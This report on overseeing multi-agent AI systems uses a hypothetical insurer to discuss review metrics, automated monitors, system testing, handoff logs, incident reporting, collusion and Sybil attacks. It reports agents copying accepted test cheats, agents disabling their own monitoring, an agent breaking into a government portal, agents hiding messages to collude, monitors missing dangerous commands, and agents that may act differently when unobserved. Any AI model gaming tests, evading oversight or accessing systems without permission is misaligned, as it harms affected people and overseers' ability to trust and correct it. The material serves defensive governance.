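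Financial regulators have also become more doubtful about human approval. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden added that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary. Reuters described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient (Seers, 2026). *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that in May, executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

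The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several banks and insurers had already made a similar case, wanting more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. These firms would save money by employing fewer reviewers, so their view needs independent support. Breeden's remark concerns approval of every action, so a person could still approve the few that matter most.

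In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member of the advisory group went further, suggesting that errors may become hard to detect and that firms may then need to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. For the insurer, that would mean checking the figures the intake agent extracts from each bill instead of the final payments.

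### Measuring whether oversight works

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action. A very low rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything or that the agents are good, and you can't tell which from the rate alone. For example, if 3% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 3% at random has the same override rate as one who finds every error.

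Response time is IMDA's other main measure, because very fast approvals may indicate fatigue or over-trust. A 20-second approval of a $9,000 claim is suspicious, but an experienced reviewer might need only 20 seconds for a $90 windscreen claim. A long response time doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, since they may have left the claim open while away from their desk. If managers set a minimum time, staff will learn to wait before clicking "approve".

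IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', which can reveal someone who has stopped paying attention. But if most of the team has stopped paying attention, this check will instead flag anyone still reviewing properly.

Seeded test cases give more direct evidence. The insurer would add claims with known errors to the reviewers' normal work and count how many the reviewers catch. The payment system must block payment on these claims even if a reviewer approves them. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the text that its testers saw, so that no dangerous command could run.

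Seeded cases can mislead too:

- Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the insurer should use mistakes from its own past claims.
- If test cases are frequent, reviewers will be more alert than usual.
- A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the test must also count how many correct claims the reviewer rejects.
- Small tests are imprecise. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

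If reviewers record their own answer before they see the agents' figure, the insurer can also measure automation bias directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a measure of how often a person who was right at first switches to the system's wrong answer. The measure doesn't capture problems that both the person and the system missed.

### Four ways to supervise agents

Requiring human approval for each action can stop any single harmful step without the deployer having to predict which one it will be. This is sensible for a new system's first few weeks. But it creates the long stream of harmless requests that makes people stop reading. Each request also shows only one step, so a reviewer can miss a harmful combination like the one Dayos's tiers allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a permission request doesn't ensure that the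 user understands it or can assess its consequences.

Approving a plan gives the reviewer fewer and more meaningful decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. After a hailstorm, the insurer's reviewer could spend 20 minutes on a plan for handling 300 similar claims instead of 30 hours on the claims themselves. But agents change course when they observe something new, so an approved plan may not describe what happens. Software has to compare each action with the plan and request new approval when they differ.

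Supervising exceptions means letting agents work and stepping in when something looks wrong. As users of Anthropic's agent gain experience, they tend to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This uses people's time well if problems are visible, but a misread deductible isn't visible because the payment looks like any other. A single fault can also raise hundreds of alerts at once, and Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

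Agents can also monitor other agents. In Anthropic's study, the company's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence it. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with this check as the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

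Automated monitors also make mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, often because the check treated a vague request as permission for a drastic action. The six cyber agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But the agents' agreement may add little assurance if they all run on the same model.

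Adding a human reviewer to an automated check may not help much. In Anthropic's study, testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Apparently, either those commands were harder for people to spot too, or the testers weren't reading closely enough. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A monitor may be most useful for choosing what people review. Suppose the insurer's checking agent catches half of the 59 wrong claims and flags 0.4% of the correct ones by mistake, which was the false-alarm rate for ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier tests. It would send a reviewer about 38 claims a day, about 30 of them wrong. Reviewers are more likely to stay alert when most of the claims they see need correcting than when 97% are fine.

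With the 40 large or unusual payments and the 100 random audits, the reviewers' work would come to about 18 hours a day. Only the random audits would reveal what the checking agent misses, though the insurer might be tempted to drop them because they take more than half of that time and find the fewest errors.

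## Testing the whole system, keeping records and reporting incidents

Random audits find errors only after the insurer has paid the claims. Tests before launch can find many of them sooner, and a regulator can ask to see the results. Testing agents one at a time is easier than testing them together. The insurer could give its intake agent 500 old repair bills and compare the figures the agent extracts with the ones staff recorded. This would catch misread bills but not the misread deductible, because that error appears only when the two agents work together.

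### Tests of the whole system

In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which extends NIST's AI risk management framework to agents. According to Speeki's *Multi-agent systems*, deployers should, under the profile, test the entire system in realistic conditions, running every agent with its actual prompts, on the shared infrastructure and with the controls in place. Abstract, game-like or short tests are likely to miss important failures, such as unusual coordination that emerges only over long periods.

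Under the profile, deployers should also compare the group's results with those of single agents that each do part of the task, with human performance where figures exist, and with the system's own past performance (PPC Land, *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, 2026).

The insurer could build a copy of its system with the same permissions and rate limits but a dummy bank, and run six tests on it.

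| Test | What the insurer does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Runs old claims with known answers through all four agents | How many payments and rejections are wrong |
| Comparison | Gives the same claims to a single agent and to staff | Whether four agents are worth having |
| Poor conditions | Cuts off the policy database, or sends a day's claims in an hour | Whether agents wait, keep retrying or make up answers |
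| Faulty agent | Makes the intake agent enter wrong amounts | How far the errors spread |
| Hostile agent | Replaces the assessment agent with a script that orders improper payments | Whether permits and limits hold |
| Long run | Keeps the system working for two weeks | Whether small errors accumulate |

The faulty-agent test reveals the most about links. If the insurer plants 100 wrong amounts, the policy-limit software might block ten and the checking agent might return 50, leaving 40 that the payment agent pays. The insurer can then make the checking agent clear everything, which lets 90 wrong amounts through and shows how much the insurer depends on that agent. It should also check whether claims where it planted nothing are affected, because that would reveal a link missing from the map.

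A script works better as the hostile agent than a model instructed to misbehave, since the model may refuse. Speeki lists two more scenarios from the profile. In one, agents have contradictory goals, and in the other, an agent lacks key information that another agent has.

One successful run shows little, because an agent can handle the same claim differently the next time. If a system has no failures in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Thirty clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 10%, and 300 with a rate of 1%, which would mean 20 mishandled claims a day at the insurer. The runs also have to cover different kinds of claim, because repeating one windscreen claim 300 times shows only how consistently the agents handle that claim.

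Even a good copy differs from the live business, so Reid and colleagues recommended in a 2025 report that deployers increase a system's exposure in stages and combine several kinds of evidence. The insurer could first let the agents process live claims while staff make the payments, then let the agents pay claims under $500.

These methods are immature. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report lists the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the remaining research gaps, and the Berkeley profile acknowledges that techniques for measuring emergent behaviour are underdeveloped. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the profile for proposing controls that work only if the condition they are meant to address is absent. One of the profile's examples is an agent that helps draft its own safety rules and slips in loopholes. The same problem could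 arise in testing, so the insurer shouldn't let its checking agent write the test claims or mark the results.

A regulator can't yet set a meaningful pass mark, but it can ask how the deployer tested the system and what it found. Financial firms have no shared framework for describing how reliable their agents are, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), so customers and supervisors have to rely on each firm's own description. A test report should at least give the version of every agent, the source and number of test cases, the number of runs, and every failure, including those since fixed.

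### When agents copy one another's cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how differently the same model can behave alone and in a group. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models, covering 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so every correct program failed it. It was as if the test for an adding program expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

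When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' code, where software labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models showed the same pattern less strongly. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of the gpt-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of the gpt-5.6-terra agents did, up from 17%.

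Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they arrived early. After a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

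A supervisor who saw only the 7% figure would badly misjudge how that model behaves in a team. A whole-system test should therefore include a shared record in which an earlier violation appears to have succeeded. For example, the insurer's claim form might require agents to confirm the garage's price. The insurer could plant a few paid claims in which an agent entered "confirmed" without contacting anyone, show them to the assessment agents, and count how many do the same.

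The study also somewhat supports starting every claim with an empty context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. A fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

The results are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and agents could not pass the faulty test honestly, whereas they can reach a correct answer on most insurance claims. Even within the study, cheating depended heavily on the task. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

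The results also varied by model. About four-fifths of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the headline figures mostly reflect that model's behavior. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Deployers therefore can't safely rely on either ranking instead of running their own tests.

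### What to record at each handoff

Tests will miss some failures, and the insurer then has to work out what happened. IMDA counts logging among an agent's core components, but a separate log for each agent can leave out what passed between them. The software that carries messages between agents should record the time, the claim number and six other things at every handoff. The example below comes from the insurer's original design, before it replaced free text with fixed fields.

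| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, its version and the running copy | Intake, copy 7 |
| Receiver | The same details for the other agent | Assessment, copy 12 |
| Authority | The permission behind the handoff, and its limits | May assess this claim and order one payment, up to $5,000 |
| Content | The exact message and the source of each figure | "The repair comes to $1,150" (bill, page 2) |
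| Interpretation | The receiver's restatement in fixed fields, before it acts | Amount owed: $1,150. Deductible: already subtracted |
| Result | What the receiver did next | Ordered a payment of $1,150 |

An investigator would start from the wrong payment and work backwards. The payment agent paid what the order specified, so the error came earlier. The order matches the assessment agent's interpretation of the bill, but that interpretation doesn't match the bill itself, because nobody had subtracted the deductible. So the failure began at the handoff from intake to assessment, and the insurer should change the message format. Without the interpretation field, the records would show a correct bill followed by a wrong payment, and the investigator might blame the assessment agent.

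To find where an error entered a long chain, the investigator can check the middle record first, then the middle of whichever half contains the source, and so on. With 64 handoffs, this takes about six checks. This works only if the error persisted once it appeared, so it can mislead if one agent corrected a mistake and a later agent made a new one.

The records also help to find other victims. The insurer could search for every claim in which an assessment agent recorded "already subtracted" and review those payments. Similarly, after a security failure, the authority field shows which agents acted on a permission that was stolen or should have been cancelled.

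An agent's restatement in the interpretation field is more text from the same model and may not reflect what led to the action. Ordinary software should compare the restatement with the result and flag any mismatch, such as a restated amount of $800 followed by an order for $1,150.

Storing the records costs very little. With five handoffs per claim, the insurer would create 10,000 records a day, or about 20 megabytes if each takes up two kilobytes. Privacy is a bigger concern, since the records may describe customers' injuries and finances. The Berkeley profile, as PPC Land summarises it, recommends logging only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs and setting a maximum retention period. That period has to be longer than a failure might take to discover, because a firm that deletes its records after 30 days cannot use them to investigate a failure it discovers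 60 days later.

Agents must not be able to change these records or stop the software from making them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The insurer should keep its records under a separate account that accepts new entries but lets no agent read, edit or delete old ones. If each record has a serial number, a gap in the numbers shows that an entry is missing. The payment system can refuse any order without a matching record, so switching off the logging also stops payments.

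### What late notice cost in Australia

An agent may also cause harm in someone else's system, where the owner has no records of what the agent was doing or why. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government data portal. The case shows how a warning can be delayed, but it isn't evidence about handoffs, because it involved a single agent in OpenAI's own training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from documents tabled in parliament, and the date of the last step comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

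| Step | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI documents the breach internally | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia confirms the security flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Services Australia asks OpenAI for details | 15 to 22 September | 7 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay, though better monitoring might have. The next 29 days of delay were OpenAI's choice. Bot Mutiny reports that the company wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for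 the breach and for its response.

The warning then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The damage was limited, since the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. But the flaw was still there when Services Australia checked in September, so a criminal who found it could have used it at any time in those 12 weeks. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. That was 11 days after Services Australia first saw the email. The government closed the portal, which researchers and academics had used, and moved the data to more secure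 systems.

### Who has to report

Two US state laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If these deadlines had run from the day OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, the reports would have been due on 27 August under California's law and 15 August under New York's.

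Neither law would necessarily have helped Services Australia. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an agent reading files behind a statistics portal may not qualify. Developers also report incidents to the state, but Services Australia needed to hear from OpenAI directly.

Both laws apply to companies that develop the most powerful models. New York's duties cover large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The hypothetical insurer buys its model, so neither law would require it to report anything, even if its agents underpaid thousands of customers.

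Australia may leave a similar gap. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That wording could cover deployers, but White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the measures the government has proposed so far would place the duty on AI developers.

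Deployers need a reporting duty of their own, because a developer can't see that the insurer's agents are misreading each other's figures. Their contracts should also require model suppliers to tell them about faults that could affect their systems. There is still a case for starting with developers, because they are few and a fault in one of their models can affect thousands of deployers.

### An incident form

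The form needs a clear trigger, or the insurer would have to report every $350 mistake. A regulator could require a report in any of these cases:

- An agent enters or changes a system without permission, even if it does no damage.
- An agent disables or gets around a safeguard.
- A single cause affects more than 100 people or costs more than $50,000.
- Someone outside the task loses something that the deployer can't restore.

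The last case would cover the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The numbers are illustrative, and each sector's regulator would have to adjust them. None of the triggers depends on an agent breaking its instructions, so the form also covers failures in which every agent worked as intended.

In a hypothetical case, some garages subtract the $350 deductible on their bills. After a model update, the insurer's intake agent starts entering that lower total as the cost before the deductible, so the software subtracts the $350 again. The insurer finds the fault after four days, when it has underpaid 340 claims.

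| Part | What the form asks | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact | Who can answer questions now? | Head of claims, with a direct phone number |
| 2. Event | What happened, when did it start and when did the firm find out? | 340 customers underpaid by $350 each, $119,000 in total. Started Monday, found Thursday |
| 3. Current state | Is it still happening, and what has the firm stopped? | Payments halted on Thursday at 3 p.m. |
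| 4. People affected | Who has lost something, and has the firm told them? | Customers of garages that subtract the deductible. Letters go out on Friday |
| 5. System | Which agents, models and outside parties took part? | Intake, assessment and checking, on one model. No outside agents |
| 6. Spread | At which handoff did it begin, and which agents passed it on? | Intake to assessment. Checking cleared all 340 claims |
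| 7. Safeguards | Which worked, which failed and which were missing? | Format check passed a valid but wrong figure. A random audit found the error. No whole-system test after the update |
| 8. Open questions | What does the firm not yet know, and when will it report again? | Whether earlier claims had the same error. Next report in ten days |

The insurer would send the first four parts within 72 hours, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer, and the rest within 30 days. If an agent has entered another organisation's system, the owner should get the first four parts at the same time as the regulator. The regulator has to publish an address that somebody monitors day and night, and confirm receipt of each report.

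Part 6 distinguishes the form from an ordinary incident report. If many firms report that a checking agent cleared the original error, the regulator can see a pattern that no single firm could establish. The form should offer fixed choices for the type of failure, such as miscoordination or propagation, with room for a description, so that the regulator can compare answers.

Near misses belong on the form too, because a payment that a permit blocked can reveal the same weakness as one that went through. Firms will report few near misses if every report risks a penalty, and too many trivial reports could make the serious cases hard to find. A short quarterly summary of near misses would probably be enough. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile goes further, recommending that organisations add incidents to public collections such as the AI Incident Database. The insurer could do that after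 removing its customers' details and fixing the flaw.

A firm should also be able to correct its first report without a penalty for the original mistake. If an early error could count against the insurer, its lawyers would have good reason to delay the report until the investigation was complete, as OpenAI did.

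## Guidance for agents that belong to different organisations

An insurer can record on an incident form which of its own agents passed on an error. It can't do this for an agent that belongs to a customer, a garage or another insurer, because it has no access to that agent's logs. It also can't test, restrict or shut down that agent. When no single deployer controls every agent, many safeguards depend on agreements with other organisations or on services that someone else has to run.

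### When a customer sends an agent

The insurer can end up in this position without changing anything, because a customer's AI assistant can turn a system that looks like the insurer's own into a shared one. Reid and colleagues warn that a supplier can have the same effect when it starts using agents. Buying an agent from an AI company does not, because Reid and colleagues count the buyer and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

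The insurer's earlier tests may no longer apply when an agent contacts it instead of a person. A person who gets a vague answer might call back the next day, while an agent might repeat the question 400 times in an hour. The agent might also accept a low settlement within a second, before its owner has seen the offer.

A separate channel for agents would help with those that identify themselves. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. But nobody can force every agent to identify itself, and capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to tell people from software. A regulator should therefore tell deployers to choose the governance tier according to who could use a channel, regardless of who it was designed for.

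### What a participation agreement has to settle

Organisations that deal with each other regularly can do better by agreeing on common rules. Suppose the insurer joins a platform where agents from 20 insurers approve car repairs and agents from 400 garages book them. Each company still governs its own agents. A participation agreement binds the companies, and the platform's software enforces the rules it can check automatically.

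| Subject | What members agree to | What the platform runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Joint tests before an agent joins and after major changes | A test copy of the platform | Nobody can test every combination of agents |
| Identity | A named organisation answers for each agent | A register whose entries it can cancel at once | A known owner may still be dishonest |
| Messages | Fixed meanings for important terms | Software that rejects incomplete messages | A valid message can still mean different things to two firms |
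| Monitoring | Sharing records and incidents | A monitor that covers all members | Shared data may expose commercial secrets |
| Circuit breakers | Accepting common limits and halts | Quotas, delays and automatic halts | A false alarm stops everyone |
| Disputes | An arbitrator, rules of evidence and a cancellation period | A record that no member can secretly alter | Decisions take days or weeks |

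Joint admission tests are necessary because agents that pass individual tests can still fail when they work together. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when used together, but in under 3% when used separately. The experiment tested deliberate misuse of old models, so the platform cannot use these figures to estimate how often accidents will happen.

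The repair platform has 8,000 possible pairings of an insurer with a garage, too many to test each one. It could test each new agent against ten varied test agents, including one that gives false reports about finished work and one that never replies. It would also need to update the test agents, because an agent that works well with today's members may encounter quite different ones in six months.

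Fixed message formats are less effective between companies than within one. Suppose the insurer's agent marks a $3,000 repair as "authorised", meaning that the garage may inspect the car and send a quote. The garage's agent takes the word to mean that work can begin, and the mechanics fit the parts. The platform's software accepts the message because every field is complete. The agreement therefore has to define "authorised". Reid and colleagues also recommend that both agents restate the terms in a structured form before a deal becomes binding, which would have revealed the difference.

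A deal between companies is also harder to undo. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. During negotiations, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it commits the company to a price above the new limit. The supplier might ship the goods before anyone notices. The platform could require both agents' authority to be checked again at the moment of agreement, then give the companies 24 hours to cancel.

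### Monitoring, limits and disputes on a shared platform

Some patterns are visible only when several members' data is combined. A garage might bill five insurers for the same repair, and each insurer would see one ordinary claim. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. The repair platform could do the same by comparing coded vehicle numbers and alerting the insurers affected. It should be much more careful with prices, because a monitor that passes one garage's planned prices to another could help them collude.

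Members need common limits when they share something that can run out. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishery or a pasture. Under neutral instructions, the agents depleted it quickly in most rounds even though a sustainable strategy was available. On the repair platform, agents might reserve far more inspection appointments than they need, in case a customer wants one. An insurer that tells its agent to hold back loses appointments to the others. The platform could solve this by giving each of the 20 insurers 15 of the 300 daily appointments and reallocating any that they return.

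A platform can also impose a short delay between each agent's decision and its effect, which gives people time to react if thousands of agents suddenly make the same choice. The platform's circuit breaker can then halt one kind of transaction for all members, which no single insurer could do. The agreement should specify who may lift the halt and who bears the losses if the alarm was false. Otherwise, the operator may hesitate to use the circuit breaker.

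Disputes will often depend on which agent caused the harm, which is difficult to establish even with complete records. Nugteren cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. Members can sign their own logs, which prevents them from changing their account later, but a signature doesn't prove that the original entry was true.

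The agreement therefore needs a default for cases nobody can reconstruct. For the $3,000 repair, the insurer and the garage might each pay half. This is crude, but the customer gets the car back without waiting for an investigation. If the platform runs its own agents, someone else should judge the disputes that involve them.

### How prices can rise without an agreement

Two companies' agents can also harm customers while both companies benefit. Suppose two suppliers sell windscreens on the platform, each using an agent told to maximise profit. A windscreen costs each supplier $60. Competition has pushed the price down to $70, at which each sells 50 a day and earns $500. Prices could then rise as follows:

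1. One agent tries $75. It loses sales for an hour, until the other agent sees that it can also earn more at $75 and follows.
2. The agents repeat this until both charge $90. Each now sells 45 windscreens a day and earns $1,350.
3. One agent tests a cut to $85. At that price it would sell 80 a day and earn $2,000, as long as its rival stayed at $90.
4. The rival matches the cut within an hour. Each supplier now earns $1,150 a day, less than before the cut.
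5. Both agents return to $90 and stop trying lower prices.

The high price is stable because the agents respond quickly to a price cut. The cut earns the first supplier an extra $650 a day until the rival matches it, then costs the supplier $200 a day. If a human manager takes ten days to respond, the first supplier gains $6,500, and it takes more than a month of lower prices to wipe out that gain. If an agent responds in an hour, the gain is only $27 and is gone about three hours later. Both agents can learn this from prices and sales alone. Customers pay $20 more per windscreen, though nobody told the agents to collude and they never exchanged a message.

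Economists call this tacit collusion, and experiments suggest that language models can do it. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites market simulations by Fish and colleagues in which agents built on language models set prices over many rounds. Their prices settled above the competitive level, and the result was sensitive to the wording of the prompts. Keppo and colleagues found that having more agents, and more variety among them, can reduce the risk.

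These results come from simulations, and real markets have changing costs and new competitors that might disrupt the pattern. The CMA notes that researchers have not reached an overall consensus. The 36% rise in German petrol margins comes from a real market, but it involved older pricing software. Together, the studies justify testing pricing agents before use, but a regulator can't use them to determine how much customers are overpaying now because of these agents.

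Agents might also collude through hidden messages. In work by Motwani and colleagues, which the CMA also cites, agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocuous message about the weather. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Buscemi and colleagues in which GPT-4o agents played repeated two-player games and developed simple signals of the kind secret collusion would require. Neither study shows that companies' pricing agents do this in practice.

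### Safeguards against collusion

| Safeguard | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No free text between competitors' agents | Removes the easiest way to agree on prices | Agents can still respond to each other's prices |
| Reading agents' reasoning | May reveal a plan to keep prices high | The written reasoning may be incomplete, and training against it can teach concealment |
| Watching prices across the platform | Detects matching rises that one seller can't see | A rise in the cost of glass also moves prices together |
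| Testing with "no monitoring is active" in the prompt | Shows whether an agent behaves differently when apparently unobserved | The agent may recognise the test |
| More sellers and more varied agents | Makes a stable high price harder to maintain | The platform can't easily create new suppliers |

Reid and colleagues propose most of these measures and point out that a company whose agent colludes makes more money, so it has little reason to look for the problem. The platform therefore has to require the checks, but it may not be neutral either. If it takes a percentage of each sale, higher prices could increase its income. A competition authority needs access to the price data so that detection doesn't depend on the platform's goodwill.

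A seller can test its own agent before launch by running two copies in a simulated market where the competitive price is known to be, say, $70. If the price settles at $90, the seller should change the prompt and repeat the test with several wordings. The CMA suggests stress-testing prompts in this way and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Passing the test would be reassuring only about the opponents and market conditions it included.

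The law applies more easily to some kinds of collusion than to others. Rivals that agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement are breaking the law. The CMA cites a 2016 case in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to do it. Companies can also collude illegally by sending confidential information through a shared pricing service. *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, by the law firm TLT, reports that on 2 March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into whether the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott had done this through a tool run by CoStar.

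The windscreen suppliers would be a harder case. The UK's ban covers agreements and "concerted practices", and two agents that only react to public prices may have neither. The CMA can instead investigate the whole market and order remedies without proving that the companies reached an understanding. If it does prove a breach, it can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover. The CMA also offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones, but an employee may have nothing to report if the agents reached the high price on their own.

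### Open environments: lock down or join

In an open environment, the organisations have no agreement to rely on. The insurer's agent may meet a garage's agent that it has never dealt with, on a website that neither company runs. Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate there, apart from staying out.

The insurer can restrict its agent so tightly that even a hostile counterpart can achieve very little. The agent might accept documents, answer questions from an approved set of sources and report the status of a claim, but have no power to change an account or agree to a price. This works today without anyone else's cooperation, but the agent can't do much for honest customers either. A customer whose assistant tries to negotiate a replacement car would have to wait for a member of staff.

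Alternatively, the insurer can give its agent more freedom but let it deal only with agents that meet voluntary standards. Its agent would look up the other agent in a public register, verify a credential that names the other agent's owner, and check that both agents follow the same rules for messages. This could eventually support far more useful services. The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents, and self-hosted agents often have no verifiable identity. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* describes a workshop whose participants disagreed about how fast the field is moving but agreed that the ability to identify who is acting, and for whom, remains deeply limited.

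Cancelling a credential is also difficult. If a garage loses its licence, the issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone who might check the garage's credential. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

The insurer shouldn't let its agent fill these gaps by judging a stranger's honesty from conversation. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Agents playing the deceiver won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. A party game is very different from a negotiation over a repair, but the result doesn't support relying on an agent's intuition.

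For most deployers, restricting access by other organisations' agents is the better default for now. Deployers can then open one function at a time to agents with verified owners, starting with actions that are easy to reverse. A verified identity should not give an agent access to every function, since a licensed garage, for example, can still send a false bill.

### One party that poses as many

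An agent can also consult other agents' experience of a stranger, as people do with online reviews. A Sybil attack defeats this by making one party look like many. Suppose the insurer's agent accepts a new parts supplier only if at least 90% of the reports about it in a public reputation system are positive:

1. A dishonest supplier has ten genuine reports, and four are positive, so its score is 40%.
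2. It registers 90 more agents under different names, which costs almost nothing.
3. These agents trade with one another for a few weeks to build up believable histories.
4. Each of them files a positive report about the supplier. The score rises to 94 out of 100, or 94%.
5. The insurer's agent checks the score, pays a deposit and never receives the parts.
6. When complaints arrive, the supplier abandons its name and starts again with a new one.

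The reputation system counted the reports correctly but could not detect that 90 of them came from the supplier. Using a language model to summarise the reports might make things worse. Reid and colleagues cite research in which such summaries gave too much weight to praise and too little to criticism.

False identities can also influence agents directly. Reid and colleagues cite a study of debates between agents in which adding one persuasive hostile agent reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. An attacker with 90 identities could create the appearance of a majority. False identities could also make one windscreen seller look like ten competitors, so a regulator counting sellers would think the market was healthy.

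On Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about one for every 88. This shows how easy it is to create identities, but not how many owners were dishonest, since one person can have legitimate reasons to run many agents.

The most direct safeguard is to tie every agent to a verified owner. The system would then detect that the supplier had written 90 of its own reports, discard them and return the score to 40%. The owner needs to be a person or organisation that is hard to duplicate, which usually means checking official documents, a phone number or a bank card. Such checks are slow, expensive and intrusive, and they exclude honest people who lack the right documents. They also don't stop an attacker from paying 90 real people to register, just as some sellers pay for fake reviews.

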